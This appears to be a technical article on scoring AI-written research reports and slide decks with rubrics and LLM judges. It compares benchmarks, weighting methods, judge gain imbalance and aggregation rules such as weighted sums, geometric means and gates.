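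Weights run from −5 to +5. A criterion with a weight of 4 or 5 in either direction is mandatory, and the others are optional. A report that misses a mandatory criterion worth 5 points can still make up for it by meeting two optional ones worth 3 each, so the weighted sum doesn't enforce the mandatory criteria. The benchmark also separates what the user asked for from what an informed reader would expect anyway. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects even if the user didn't ask about them. The best agents met less than 68% of the criteria on average, which Sharma and colleagues attribute mainly to missed implicit context and weak reasoning about what the agents had found.

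LifeSearch, a newer benchmark from the Chinese technology company Tencent, has no penalties. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes 203 tasks in Chinese and English, from comparing university fees to researching competitors. The 4,014 criteria cover seven components: instruction following, coverage, factual accuracy, evidence and citations, reasoning, task success and presentation. Annotators give each criterion a weight between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1, and the judge passes or fails it. The score is the total weight of the criteria passed divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4%.

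The annotators' weights can change a report's score a lot. One report, which compared two ways of building an application in a software tool called Dify, passed 14 of 18 criteria (78%) but scored only 60.4%. The four criteria it failed must have had the other 39.6% of the weight, which makes them on average more than twice as heavy as the ones it passed. It failed one of them because it listed two ways to start a workflow but didn't mention that users can't combine them.

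### Scores relative to a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model judge to write the rubrics and set the weights. Its scoring method, RACE, has four components: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. For each task, the judge proposes weights for the four components several times, and RACE averages the proposals. The judge then writes criteria for each component. The criteria weights within a component add up to 1, so the number of criteria doesn't change that component's share of the total.

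The judge reads the report alongside a reference report on the same task and scores both from 0 to 10 on every criterion. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges tended to give uniformly high marks to reports that they read alone. The final score is:

score = report's weighted mark / (report's weighted mark + reference's weighted mark)

Here is how it might work for the warehouse report, with the weights that Du and colleagues give in an example about investing in charging stations for electric cars:

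| Component | Weight | Report | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 5 | 8 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 | 8 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted mark | | 6.65 | 8.00 |

The score is 6.65 / 14.65, or 45.4%, where 50% would mean the two reports were equally good. If the report's mark for insight rose from 5 to 7, the score would rise to only 47.9%. The formula compresses the scores, so small gaps can reflect sizeable differences in the marks. Even a report with half the reference's mark would get 33%.

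The choice of reference also affects the scores. Du and colleagues took their references from Google's research agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used the same model as the judge. That agent came first with 48.9%, ahead of OpenAI's with 47.0%. A score close to 50% is to be expected when an agent is compared with its own earlier work, and the judge may have favoured a style that it shared with the agent. Sharma and colleagues criticise this reliance on model-written rubrics and references as circular. Later users have also changed the judge, for example to Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Dr.Credit* (2026), so RACE scores from different papers may not be comparable.

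### Checking claims against sources

A judge scoring a deck that summarises a supplied document can compare the two directly. A research report may rely on dozens of web pages, which someone has to open to check the report's claims. The criteria in LifeSearch avoid this by including the answer. An illustrative criterion from Wang and colleagues gives a subscription's price on a particular date, so the judge only has to see whether the report gives the same price. This works well for facts the annotators expected, but the judge can't use it to verify anything else in the report.

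Du and colleagues check the report's claims with a separate procedure called FACT. A language model extracts each cited statement, merges duplicates, retrieves the cited page and decides whether the page supports the statement. FACT then counts the supported statements and calculates their share of all cited statements. On a sample of 100 statements, the model agreed with people on 96% of those they considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported.

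The number of supported statements and the accuracy rate can favour different agents. Google's agent averaged 111 supported statements per report with 81% accuracy, and Perplexity's averaged 31 with 90%. Google's reports therefore averaged roughly 25 unsupported statements each, and Perplexity's roughly three. A reader who wants leads to follow up might choose Google's report, while one who has to sign off on every claim might prefer Perplexity's.

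Neither number affects the RACE total, because the method removes citations before the judge sees the report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro got nearly the same total, 40.7% and 40.2%, although the cited pages supported 94% of Claude's cited statements and only 39% of Sonar's. *DEER* (2025) also measures verification separately from report quality. Separate results are useful if people read both, but anyone who saw only the RACE totals would think Claude and Sonar were about equally good.

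Including citation criteria in the total doesn't guarantee that anyone opens the sources either. Wu and colleagues ran all 100 DRACO tasks with web search switched off, and the judge saw only the question, the answer and the criteria. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.5%. This score can't be compared with Perplexity's results because of the partial credit and the different judge, but a model can evidently earn most of the points on a research benchmark without searching the web.

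### Length and argument

A brief for a deck usually limits the number of slides, but a report can keep growing, and each extra page is another chance to meet a criterion. If the warehouse report meets 12 of 20 equally weighted criteria, adding an appendix that meets four more raises its score from 60% to 80%, even though the board may not find the appendix useful.

Across the 12 agents that Wang and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between average report length and score was 0.60. GPT-5.6 Sol came first and wrote about 23,700 characters per report, nearly twice as many as any other agent. But Tencent's Hy4 Preview scored 49.7% with about 10,000 characters, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro scored only 43.1% with about 12,100. Some of the correlation may exist because better agents find more worth including. Still, a rubric without penalties gives agents no reason to leave anything out, and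 training on its total can make reports longer. Negative criteria for irrelevant material discourage padding, but rubric writers may not think to include them.

A report can also get a high total without making an argument. Under the warehouse rubric, a report could state every fact, cite its source, open with a recommendation and avoid both faults, but never explain why the gain from faster deliveries justifies the rent. It would lose 10 points out of 50 and score 80%, even though the board needs that explanation to decide.

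Researchers have found it hard to write criteria for judging whether a report's arguments are valid. *RubricAtlas* (2026) uses expert reports to list the analyses that a given type of report should include, then scores how many of them a report completes. It leaves the validity of the arguments out of its combined score because the general rules tested for judging it need further validation. In *ReportLogic* (2026), the judge compares two reports on eight aspects of logical quality. For each pair, it receives specific questions, passages to look at, and examples of good and bad reasoning. This is closer to how the operations director would read the warehouse report, but it produces a preference between two reports, which is difficult to add to a list of points.

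Rubrics can also penalise sound judgement. Wu and colleagues built a system that combines the answers of three models. On a DRACO task about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans, it declined to name a best insurer without comparing the wording of the policies. The judge gave it 1 out of 4 on the criterion for ranking insurers, though its caution may have been more useful to a journalist than a confident but unsupported ranking.

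### Agreement with experts

The most detailed comparison with experts is for RACE. Du and colleagues had three experts score reports by four agents on each of 50 Chinese tasks, which gave six pairs of reports per task and 300 in all. They calculated how often each version of RACE ranked the two reports in a pair in the same order as the experts' average overall marks.

| Version | Agreement with experts |
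| --- | --- |
| Full RACE | 71.3% |
| Without any weights | 71.1% |
| Same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
| Without a reference report | 66.6% |
| Judge scores the report directly | 58.9% |

Breaking the judgement into criteria clearly helped this judge, and so did the reference report. Removing the weights changed agreement by only 0.2 points, which is less than one pair in 300, so the study gives little support for setting weights separately for each task.

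The experts agreed with one another on 68.4% of pairs, slightly less often than RACE agreed with the average of three experts. This doesn't make RACE a better judge than an expert, because that average is less noisy than any one expert's marks. RACE also disagreed with the average on more than a quarter of pairs.

Agreement looks much better for whole systems than for single reports. The four agents' average RACE scores had a correlation of 0.995 with their average marks from experts. But direct scoring by the judge reached 0.989 despite doing far worse on pairs of reports, so this measure barely distinguishes a good method from a poor one. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) similarly concludes that experts' overall preferences are useful for checking scores of whole systems but poorly suited to checking scores of single reports or components. Results based on a few systems are also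 fragile. In that study, leaving out one system raised the correlation from 0.60 to 1.00 on cases where all the experts agreed.

Perplexity's team used an internal study of how closely judges agreed with people to help choose its main judge, but published no figures from it. For LifeSearch, Wang and colleagues had people rank reports by seven agents on 30 tasks. The rank correlation between the human and rubric rankings of the agents was 0.89. Both rankings had the same top four, and they differed on the order of two of the 21 pairs of agents. Thirty tasks may be too few to separate close competitors. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro ranked above Kimi-K3 in this sample but scored lower on the full benchmark.

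The annotators also ranked the reports by factual accuracy, completeness and formatting, which are largely what the rubric measures, so some agreement was likely. That agreement is little evidence of how closely the total would match the judgment of a reader like the operations director, who looks first at whether the report makes its case.

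## Setting the weights, and how much each component really counts

The rubric for the warehouse deck gives content a weight of 5, visual design 3 and rendering 2. In a weighted average, these weights determine how many points on one component make up for a point lost on another, although most people would take them to mean that content is the most important of the three. If a deck loses one point for content, its total falls by 0.5, and it needs 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 more points for design to make up the loss. Whoever chose 5 and 3 accepted that trade-off, probably without noticing.

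For any formula that turns component scores into a total, the number of design points needed to make up for one lost point of content is roughly the total's sensitivity to content divided by its sensitivity to design. In a weighted sum, those sensitivities are the weights, so the number is always the content weight divided by the design weight, however good or bad the deck is. Munda and Nardo (2005) showed this in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* for the indices that governments and international bodies use to rank countries.

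A component's importance doesn't depend on the units it's scored in, but its exchange rate with other components does. Suppose all the company's decks score between 6 and 8 for design, and someone stretches that range to fill the whole 0-to-10 scale. One old point becomes five new ones. If the weight stays at 3, each old design point now counts five times as much, though nobody has changed their mind about how important design is. A third of an old design point now makes up for a lost point of content, where it used to take 1.67.

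### Asking for an exchange rate

An evaluator can get weights from the operations director by asking about pairs of decks. Deck A scores 7 for content and 5 for design. Deck B renders just as well and scores 8 for design. How low could deck B's content score go before the director stopped preferring it? If the answer is 6, the decks are equally good at that point, so

7c + 5d = 6c + 8d

where c and d are the weights of content and design. This gives c = 3d. If the director would also give up one point of content for four points of rendering, then c = 4r. The weights have to add up to 1, so content gets 63%, design 21% and rendering 16%. The rubric had 50%, 30% and 20%.

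A rubric with n components needs n − 1 such answers, and an extra question can check whether they are consistent. The two answers above imply that three points of design are worth four of rendering. If the director disagrees when asked directly, at least one of the answers is unreliable.

Repeating a question from a different starting score can show whether the exchange rate is constant. A director who would give up a point of content when it scores 7 might refuse to give up any when it scores 4, because the board couldn't use a deck with less. No weighted average can represent that preference, though a gate might.

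Munda and Nardo consider this the only consistent way to set weights for a weighted sum, though they admit it is much harder than asking people what is important. They also say it requires scores without any uncertainty, so it can't be applied strictly with an LLM judge that might give the same deck a 6 or a 7. Approximate answers are still useful because they at least concern the units the rubric uses.

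### Why stated and effective weights differ

Even a carefully chosen weight doesn't determine how much a component affects a ranking. Suppose an evaluator scores a batch of decks from 0 to 1 for rendering and content and gives the two equal weights. The scores are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for rendering and 0.20 for content. The variance of the total is

0.5² × 0.02² + 0.5² × 0.20² = 0.0001 + 0.0100 = 0.0101

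Rendering accounts for about 1% of the variance and content about 99%. Their spreads differ by a factor of 10, and variance depends on the square of the spread, so their contributions differ by a factor of 100.

Whether this is a problem depends on why the rendering scores are so close together. If the decks render equally well, the exchange rate still holds, and rendering has little effect on the ranking because the decks barely differ on it. If the decks differ but the judge gives nearly all of them 0.9, the evaluator needs a better way to measure rendering. Multiplying rendering's weight by ten would equalise the two contributions, but a drop of 0.01 in rendering would then cancel a gain of 0.10 in content. If most of the spread in rendering scores is noise from the judge, half of the ranking would come from that noise.

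Components are seldom independent, so the evaluator also needs a measure that allows for correlation. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, use the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

correlation ratio = Var(E[total | component]) / Var(total)

To calculate it for design, the evaluator groups the decks by design score, finds the average total in each group, and compares the variance of those averages with the variance of all the totals. Here is an example with six decks:

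| Design score | Totals of the two decks | Average total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 and 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 and 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 and 9 | 8 |

The averages have a variance of 0.67 and the six totals have a variance of 1.67, so the ratio is 0.40. Among decks with the same design score, the variance of the totals would be 40% lower on average. With real data, few decks have exactly the same score, so the evaluator fits a curve of the total against the component. If that curve is a straight line, the ratio equals the squared correlation between the component and the total.

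Paruolo and colleagues describe a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration when rating staff. All three scores have the same spread, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and are uncorrelated with publications. The correlation ratio is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others, so publications count for about a third as much as teaching. The ratios add up to more than 1 because teaching and administration share much of their influence. An older measure from psychometrics divides the covariance between a weighted component and the total by the variance of the total. It gives shares of 23%, 39% and 39%, which add up to 100% apart from rounding, but a share can be negative when components conflict.

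The same thing can happen to a deck rubric that scores design once from the code and once from a screenshot. If those two scores rise and fall together, they will influence the ranking more than an equally weighted content score with the same spread.

In published indices, too, a component's weight can differ from its influence on the score. The 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment a weight of 11% and national income per person 33%. Yet the index varied 81% less on average among countries with the same enrolment than across all countries, and 84% less among countries with the same income. The index's four indicators were so strongly correlated that they ranked countries in much the same order, which made the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" had equal weights, but the correlation ratio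 was about two thirds for one and less than a tenth for the other. Some components of that index were negatively correlated, so their effects partly cancelled.

An evaluator can try to choose weights that give each component the influence it should have. In the dean's case, weights of 46% for publications and 27% each for teaching and administration would give all three the same correlation with the total. But for four of the indices that Paruolo and colleagues examined, no set of positive weights would have produced the importance that the developers had stated. A component that is strongly correlated with the others also correlates with the total, even if its weight is zero.

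Dividing each component by its standard deviation is a simpler fix. It removes the differences in spread but leaves the correlations. It also makes a deck's total depend on the rest of the batch, so the same deck could get a different total in next month's batch.

### How an LLM judge changes the weights

An LLM judge can make two equally weighted criteria count differently even if they are equally common and unrelated. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score, the log-probability of answering "yes" minus the log-probability of answering "no". A score above 0 means "yes", and a higher score means a more confident "yes".

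A criterion's gain is its average score for documents that meet it minus its average score for documents that don't. Suppose the judge gives "each option has a cost estimate" an average of 7 when a deck meets it and −5 when it doesn't, a gain of 12. "The level of detail suits a board" is harder to judge and averages 2 and −1, a gain of 3. With equal weights, meeting the cost criterion raises the total four times as much as meeting the detail criterion. A criterion's effective coefficient is its weight multiplied by its gain. Fan and colleagues call the differences in gain "reward gain imbalance".

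The imbalance remains even if the judge answers only yes or no. The gain is then the judge's pass rate on documents that meet the criterion minus its pass rate on documents that don't. A perfect judge would have a gain of 1 on every criterion. Mistral-7B, a small model that Fan and colleagues used as a judge, averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

To see when this changes a ranking, write each score as

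score = baseline + gain × (1 if the deck meets the criterion, otherwise 0) + residual

The baseline is the criterion's average score for decks that fail it, and the residual is whatever is left over. When the evaluator subtracts deck B's total from deck A's, the baselines cancel. Each remaining gain can be written as the average gain plus a deviation from it, which splits the difference into three parts:

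total A − total B = base signal + gain imbalance + residual difference

base signal = average gain × (criteria A meets − criteria B meets) / K

gain imbalance = (sum of deviations for criteria only A meets − sum of deviations for criteria only B meets) / K

Here K is the number of criteria, and the residual difference is the sum of A's residuals minus the sum of B's, also divided by K. Suppose there are three criteria: cost estimates (gain 12), labelled axes (gain 6) and level of detail (gain 3). The average gain is 7. Deck A has labelled axes and the right level of detail, while deck B has only the cost estimates.

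| Part | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base signal | 7 × (2 − 1) / 3 | 2.33 |
| Gain imbalance | ((−1) + (−4) − 5) / 3 | −3.33 |
| Sum before residuals | | −1.00 |

Deck A meets more criteria, but deck B gets the higher total unless the residuals favour A by more than a point. If deck A had included the cost estimates instead, the imbalance could have widened its lead. On PointRubric, a dataset with the true answer for every criterion, totals from Mistral-7B ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

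Correcting the scores so that every criterion has a gain of 1 made rankings less accurate when Fan and colleagues tried it. They subtracted each criterion's baseline and divided by its gain, using the true answers, which an evaluator wouldn't normally have. The share of response groups that the totals put in exactly the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%.

This happens because dividing by the gain also rescales the residuals. If the residuals are typically about 2 points on every criterion, the division reduces them to 0.17 for the cost estimates but only 0.67 for the level of detail. The criterion that the judge could hardly assess now contributes four times as much noise as the one it assessed well. Its small gain had reduced its effective weight, which was appropriate for an unreliable criterion, and equalising the gains removed that reduction.

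The procedure may have exaggerated the fall. If every response in a group met a criterion, or every response failed it, there was no gain to divide by, so the criterion kept its original score, which was on a much larger scale. But accuracy also fell, from 74.58% to 71.70%, when the researchers first converted the scores to probabilities between 0 and 1, where the difference in scale matters far less.

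Fan and colleagues had more success with limiting extreme scores. For each group of responses, they split the scores into a low and a high cluster, took the median of each, and moved any score outside those two medians to the nearer one. This raised accuracy from 75.30% to 77.22%. Without any limits, replacing Mistral-7B with a larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, raised accuracy to 84.89%, so changing the judge helped much more than limiting its scores.

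### Five sources of weights

| Source | What it requires | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | Nothing | Several minor or overlapping criteria can outweigh an essential one |
| Experts | Time from people who know the documents | Experts usually state importance, not exchange rates |
| Learning from preferences | Many documents that people have compared or marked | The weights may not suit other tasks or judges |
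| Comparing the importance of criteria | A language model that compares every pair | Someone has to choose how much more an important criterion counts |
| Judge confidence | Repeated judgements and some correct answers | Qualities that are hard to judge lose influence |

Applying expert weights to a judge's scores may not improve accuracy, even when the weights are correct. PointRubric's official weights are 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. In one experiment, Fan and colleagues used those weights to define the correct ranking, then tried to reproduce it from the judge's scores. Compared with equal weights, the official weights raised accuracy in four of ten settings, lowered it in four and made no difference in two. The judge's gains had already changed how much each criterion counted, and a weight of 3 multiplies the existing gain.

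Weights that a small neural network learned from labelled examples did better, raising accuracy in nine of the ten settings. Learned weights also did better in *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks for online shops. With equal weights, its totals agreed with people's preferences 82.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 85.2% with one set of learned weights for all tasks, 87.1% with a set for each category of task, and 89.0% with a set for each task. Learning weights for a task requires people's preferences on that task, so the 89.0% figure doesn't show how well the totals would agree with people on a new one.

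Learned weights may also depend on the judge and on the people who supplied the preferences. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits weights to the overall preferences of several LLM judges. One version of Google's Gemma model weighted following instructions above correctness, while another weighted empathy above correctness. Longer answers tended to win in one set of reference preferences and lose in another, so a company that borrowed weights from either set would also adopt that set's preference for longer or shorter answers.

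In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a language model compare the importance of criteria two at a time. The model judges each pair in both orders, and a criterion wins only if the two answers agree. The winner is meant to get a fixed multiple of the loser's weight, and a standard calculation finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons. Suppose content beats design and both beat rendering. With a multiple of 2, the weights are 49%, 31% and 20%, almost exactly those in the warehouse rubric. But the multiple is chosen in advance, and a multiple of 3 would give 58%, 28% and 14%.

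This is less of a problem with yes-or-no criteria, because choosing which of two criteria a deck should meet already means trading one for the other. The number of comparisons is a bigger obstacle. A rubric with 54 criteria, the average in PresentBench, would need 54 × 53 = 2,862 comparisons for each task.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, base the weights on the judge's confidence. The judge assesses each criterion six times, with the question worded differently each time, and the majority decides. The weight depends on how close the vote was. To set it, the researchers assume the majority is right and measure how far the vote is from the majority's answer. The weight is the share of about 2,000 judgements with known answers that were at least that far from the truth. A unanimous vote gets a weight of 1 before scaling. A 4–2 vote is a third of the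 way from the majority's answer, so if 15% of the known cases were at least that far from the truth, its weight is 0.15.

Because these weights depend on the document, the same criterion can count differently in two decks. Suppose two decks each meet two of three criteria. If the judge fails the first deck on the third criterion with full confidence, that deck scores 2/3, or 67%. If it splits 4–2 towards failing the second deck, that deck scores 2/2.15, or 93%. Confidence also depends on how easy a criterion is to check, which has little to do with how much people care about it. In the warehouse deck, the judge would probably have high confidence about the labelled axes and low confidence about whether the charts support the argument, which is what the director minded most.

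### The case for equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that equal weights are often good enough and sometimes better than fitted ones. One example used staff ratings of 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon, made some years after admission. The task was to predict these ratings from each student's test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous university.

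| Prediction | Correlation with later ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Admissions committee's own rating | 0.19 |
| Weights fitted to half the students, tested on the others | 0.38 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

The committee's figure covers only 23 of the students, so it is the least certain of the three. The result for equal weights is easier to explain. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. According to Dawes, they need about 15 to 20 observations per predictor before they do better than equal weights on new cases. A rubric with three components would need 45 to 60 marked decks, which the warehouse company could manage. A rubric with 54 criteria would need 810 to 1,080, and the criteria usually change with the task.

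Dawes also argued that people are good at choosing which information to consider but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the coded features did.

This argument has limits when applied to documents. The Oregon study divided each predictor by its standard deviation before weighting them equally, so its results don't justify adding raw scores with very different spreads. The method also assumes that a higher score is better whatever the other scores are. And researchers could test their predictions against later outcomes for the students and patients. A deck often has no comparable outcome, and the thing to predict is the overall judgement itself. Dawes's results are a good reason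 not to fit 54 weights to a few dozen decks, but they don't show that an equally weighted total is more accurate than the director's judgement.

### Does reweighting help?

Papers from October 2026 disagree about this. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) used criteria from experts, kept those criteria and the judge's answers fixed, and changed only how they combined them. They measured how often the total picked the response that people preferred. A "flat" method puts all the criteria into one sum, while a "tree" method first groups them into broader components.

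| Combination | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Tree | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Flat, reweighted | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Tree, reweighted | 72.53% | 71.33% |

Neither grouping nor reweighting gave a consistent gain. Yang and colleagues also kept the criteria and answers fixed, but found that their importance weights beat equal weights on all six benchmarks they tried, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Pan and colleagues reported gains of 1.5 to 13.4 points from confidence weights across five benchmarks and three judges.

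Much of the disagreement comes from what each team used as a baseline. Qian and colleagues' flat method already weighted criteria by importance, which a language model had rated from 1 to 5. Giving less weight to criteria that overlap with others added little to these rough weights, but this comparison does not test whether any weights are better than none. Yang and colleagues tested a version of the same reweighting against equal weights, and it gained 0.9 to 2.7 points.

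Rough weights don't always help, however. When Yang and colleagues asked a language model for numerical weights, the results ranged from 0.9 points worse than equal weights to 0.8 points better. They also chose the multiple for their own method separately for each benchmark, which may have slightly inflated its results, although accuracy changed little for multiples of 2 or more. For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du and colleagues found that removing the weights changed agreement with experts by only 0.2 points.

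Part of the larger gains for confidence weights comes from taking a majority vote over six wordings, which changes the judge's answers. On the benchmark with the 13.4-point gain, voting with equal weights raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2%. Using confidence weights with the original answers raised it to 71.6%, and doing both raised it to 75.9%. On RubricBench, voting alone made almost no difference, and the full method gained 2.2 points.

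All of these effects are small compared with the effect of the criteria. Pan and colleagues also ran RubricBench with criteria written by a language model instead of by humans. With equal weights and DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 50.1%, which is about chance. Confidence weights raised it only to 51.5%.

A company with three components and a few dozen decks can reasonably start with equal weights or a few exchange rates from the director, after checking how much each component's scores vary. Working on the criteria is then likely to help more than adjusting the weights further. The warehouse deck scored 9, 7 and 6, and the director gave it a 4. Because a weighted average always falls between the lowest and highest scores, no positive weights could bring the deck's total below 6.

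## Combining the components: sums, gates and single verdicts

A weighted sum lets strong components make up for a weak one, whatever positive weights are chosen. Preventing this requires a different aggregation rule.

Suppose the bicycle-parts company scores two new decks from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.4 for content, 0.3 for rendering and 0.3 for design.

| | Content (c) | Rendering (r) | Design (d) |
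| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deck A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Deck B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Deck A has the stronger argument and the better design, but several charts fail to load and text runs off the edge of some slides. Deck B is fairly good throughout. Here is what four common rules make of them:

| Rule | Calculation | Deck A | Deck B | Rendering score at which A catches up with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
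| Weighted sum | 0.4c + 0.3r + 0.3d | 0.690 | 0.665 | 0.12 |
| Weighted geometric mean | c^0.4 × r^0.3 × d^0.3 | 0.573 | 0.665 | 0.33 |
| Rendering gate | 0 if r is below 0.5, otherwise the weighted sum | 0 | 0.665 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | The lowest of c, r and d | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Deck A ranks above deck B under the sum but below it under the other three rules. The last column shows how much damage each rule allows in an otherwise excellent deck. Under the sum, deck A would stay ahead until its rendering score fell to 0.12.

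### What each rule assumes about quality

In the weighted sum, a fault lowers the total by the same amount however bad the deck already is. A drop of 0.1 in the rendering score takes 0.03 off the total, whether rendering starts at 0.9 or 0.2.

Under a geometric mean, a fault counts more in a component that is already weak. In deck A, a small improvement in rendering raises the total about 3.4 times as much as an equal improvement in content. In deck B, where the scores are close together, it raises the total only 0.7 times as much as an equal improvement in content. A score of 0 on any component makes the total 0.

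This rule needs a scale with a true zero. If the company had used a 1-to-5 scale, deck A's scores would be 4.6, 1.8 and 4.6, and deck B's would be 3.6, 3.8 and 3.6. Deck B would still win, but its lead, converted back to the original scale, would shrink from 0.09 to 0.05. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method for scoring the steps an AI agent takes, offers the geometric mean as a way to reward "balanced competency". It uses scores from 1 to 5, so the rule penalizes a low score less than it would on a scale starting at zero.

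Using the lowest component score as the overall score means assuming that a deck is only as good as its weakest component. This method ignores the weights, and a deck with 0.65 on everything ties with one that has a single 0.65 and two perfect scores. A judge's random errors also lower the overall score on average. If the true scores are all 0.7 and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of the three scores will average about 0.62.

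Gating on rendering assumes that a deck below some threshold is useless, and that above it rendering is one component among several. The total score therefore jumps at the threshold. Deck A gets 0 with a rendering score of 0.49 but 0.78 with a rendering score of 0.50, which easily beats deck B.

The right choice depends on whether the deck will be repaired before the board sees it. If a designer will repair it, deck A is the better starting point, because reloading a chart takes minutes and fixing a weak argument may take days. The sum ranks the decks correctly in that case. If the deck goes straight to the board, deck B is safer.

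A sum also suits qualities that are useful separately. A market survey that describes twelve competitors is worth more than one that describes ten, and a missing competitor doesn't make the other entries less useful. If no deck in the batch has a very low score on anything, the sum and the geometric mean will usually produce similar rankings, so the evaluator may as well use the one easier to explain.

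### Where to put a gate

A gate has to test for the fault directly, because a component score may already hide it. The rendering formula that Kumar and Arunachalam use gives 0.4 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.7 to a deck with all ten requested slides and the required HTML, even if none of the slides renders as an image. That deck would pass a gate set at 0.5 on the rendering score, whereas a gate on the share of slides that render would catch it.

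An evaluator can also apply a gate to each slide and then average. In *Beyond Code and Pixels* (2026), a slide passes for layout only if an LLM judge finds no severe overlap, no severe clipping and nothing severely out of bounds. The deck's layout score is the share of its rendered slides that pass. A ten-slide deck with three severe faults therefore scores 0.9 if they are all on one slide and 0.7 if they are on three different slides. This makes sense if the presenter can skip a damaged slide, but it makes less sense if that slide contains the recommendation.

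Wang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *PPTBench*, make gates decide most of the score. An AI agent sees a picture of a flow diagram from a research paper and has to rebuild it as an editable PowerPoint slide. The formula is:

score = valid file × correct process × legible × (layout + text + graphics)

Each of the first three terms is 0 or 1, and the terms in brackets add up to at most 100. A program checks the file, then an LLM judge checks whether the boxes and arrows show the same process as the original. A single reversed arrow can reduce the score to 0. The legibility gate is much more lenient and is 0 only for severe damage, such as more than half of the text boxes overflowing, overlapping or breaking badly. Smaller faults only lower the score.

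The researchers tested 36 systems, each a different combination of model, supporting software and reasoning effort. 31.74% of the slides passed every gate. Pass rates ranged from 1.8% to 80.8%, while average scores on passing slides ranged only from 63 to 97. A system's overall average is its pass rate multiplied by its average on passing slides, so the overall averages had a 0.997 correlation with the pass rates.

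When pass rates are close, the rest of the score can decide the ranking. At their second-highest effort settings, Claude Opus 5 passed 43.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 40.0%, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly ahead, 36.2 to 35.9, because its passing slides averaged 90.6 and Claude's averaged 82.4. A user who can easily check arrows might prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, while one who needs as many usable slides as possible might prefer Claude, so it helps to publish the pass rate and the average score of passing slides alongside the overall score.

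### What gates cost

The obvious drawback of pass-or-fail scoring is the loss of partial credit. On *PPTBench*, a slide with one reversed arrow gets the same 0 as an empty slide. If a new version of a model improves its bad slides a lot, but not enough for them to pass, the score doesn't change.

Gates also magnify judging errors. Suppose a deck is judged on 54 criteria, the average number in PresentBench, and the judge is right 98% of the time on each. A perfect deck would average 98% under a sum, but if it had to meet every criterion, it would pass only 34% of the time (0.98⁵⁴), assuming the errors are independent.

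Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by running the judge three times and requiring a slide to pass both judged gates in at least two rounds. If the judge wrongly rejects a good slide in 10% of rounds, the two-out-of-three rule cuts the error rate to 2.8%. This figure also assumes that errors are independent. If the judge misreads the same faint arrow in every round, more rounds won't prevent the rejection.

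Even a gate run by a program can reject good work if it tests the wrong thing. *CogEvol* (2026) describes models that produce teaching slides as structured code. In one experiment, a strict check of the code's format rejected 28 of 120 slides. After a program tidied the formatting, 26 of those 28 rendered properly.

The last drawback is ties. If most decks fail, most score 0, and an evaluator or training procedure can't use the scores to rank those decks. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) distinguishes two common rewards for following instructions: an all-or-nothing score, which is 1 only if the answer meets every requirement, and the share of requirements met. A deck that meets nine out of ten requirements scores 0 under the first and 0.9 under the second.

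An all-or-nothing reward can still work better than one based on the share of requirements met. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared the two, along with an equal mix, when training a model to follow instructions. The all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1, the mix to 55.7 and the share to 53.6. One proposed explanation is that mistakes on individual criteria add more noise to the share. Another is that tests of instruction following also require an answer to meet every requirement, so the all-or-nothing reward trained the model on the test's own rule. The result is therefore weaker evidence that this reward would work better on a test that gives partial credit.

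### Adding up the criteria or letting the judge combine them

None of these rules would have given the first warehouse deck the director's mark of 4. Its scores were 9, 7 and 6, so its geometric mean is 7.0 and its minimum is 6, and it has no obvious fault that would trigger a gate. An evaluator can instead have the judge combine the scores.

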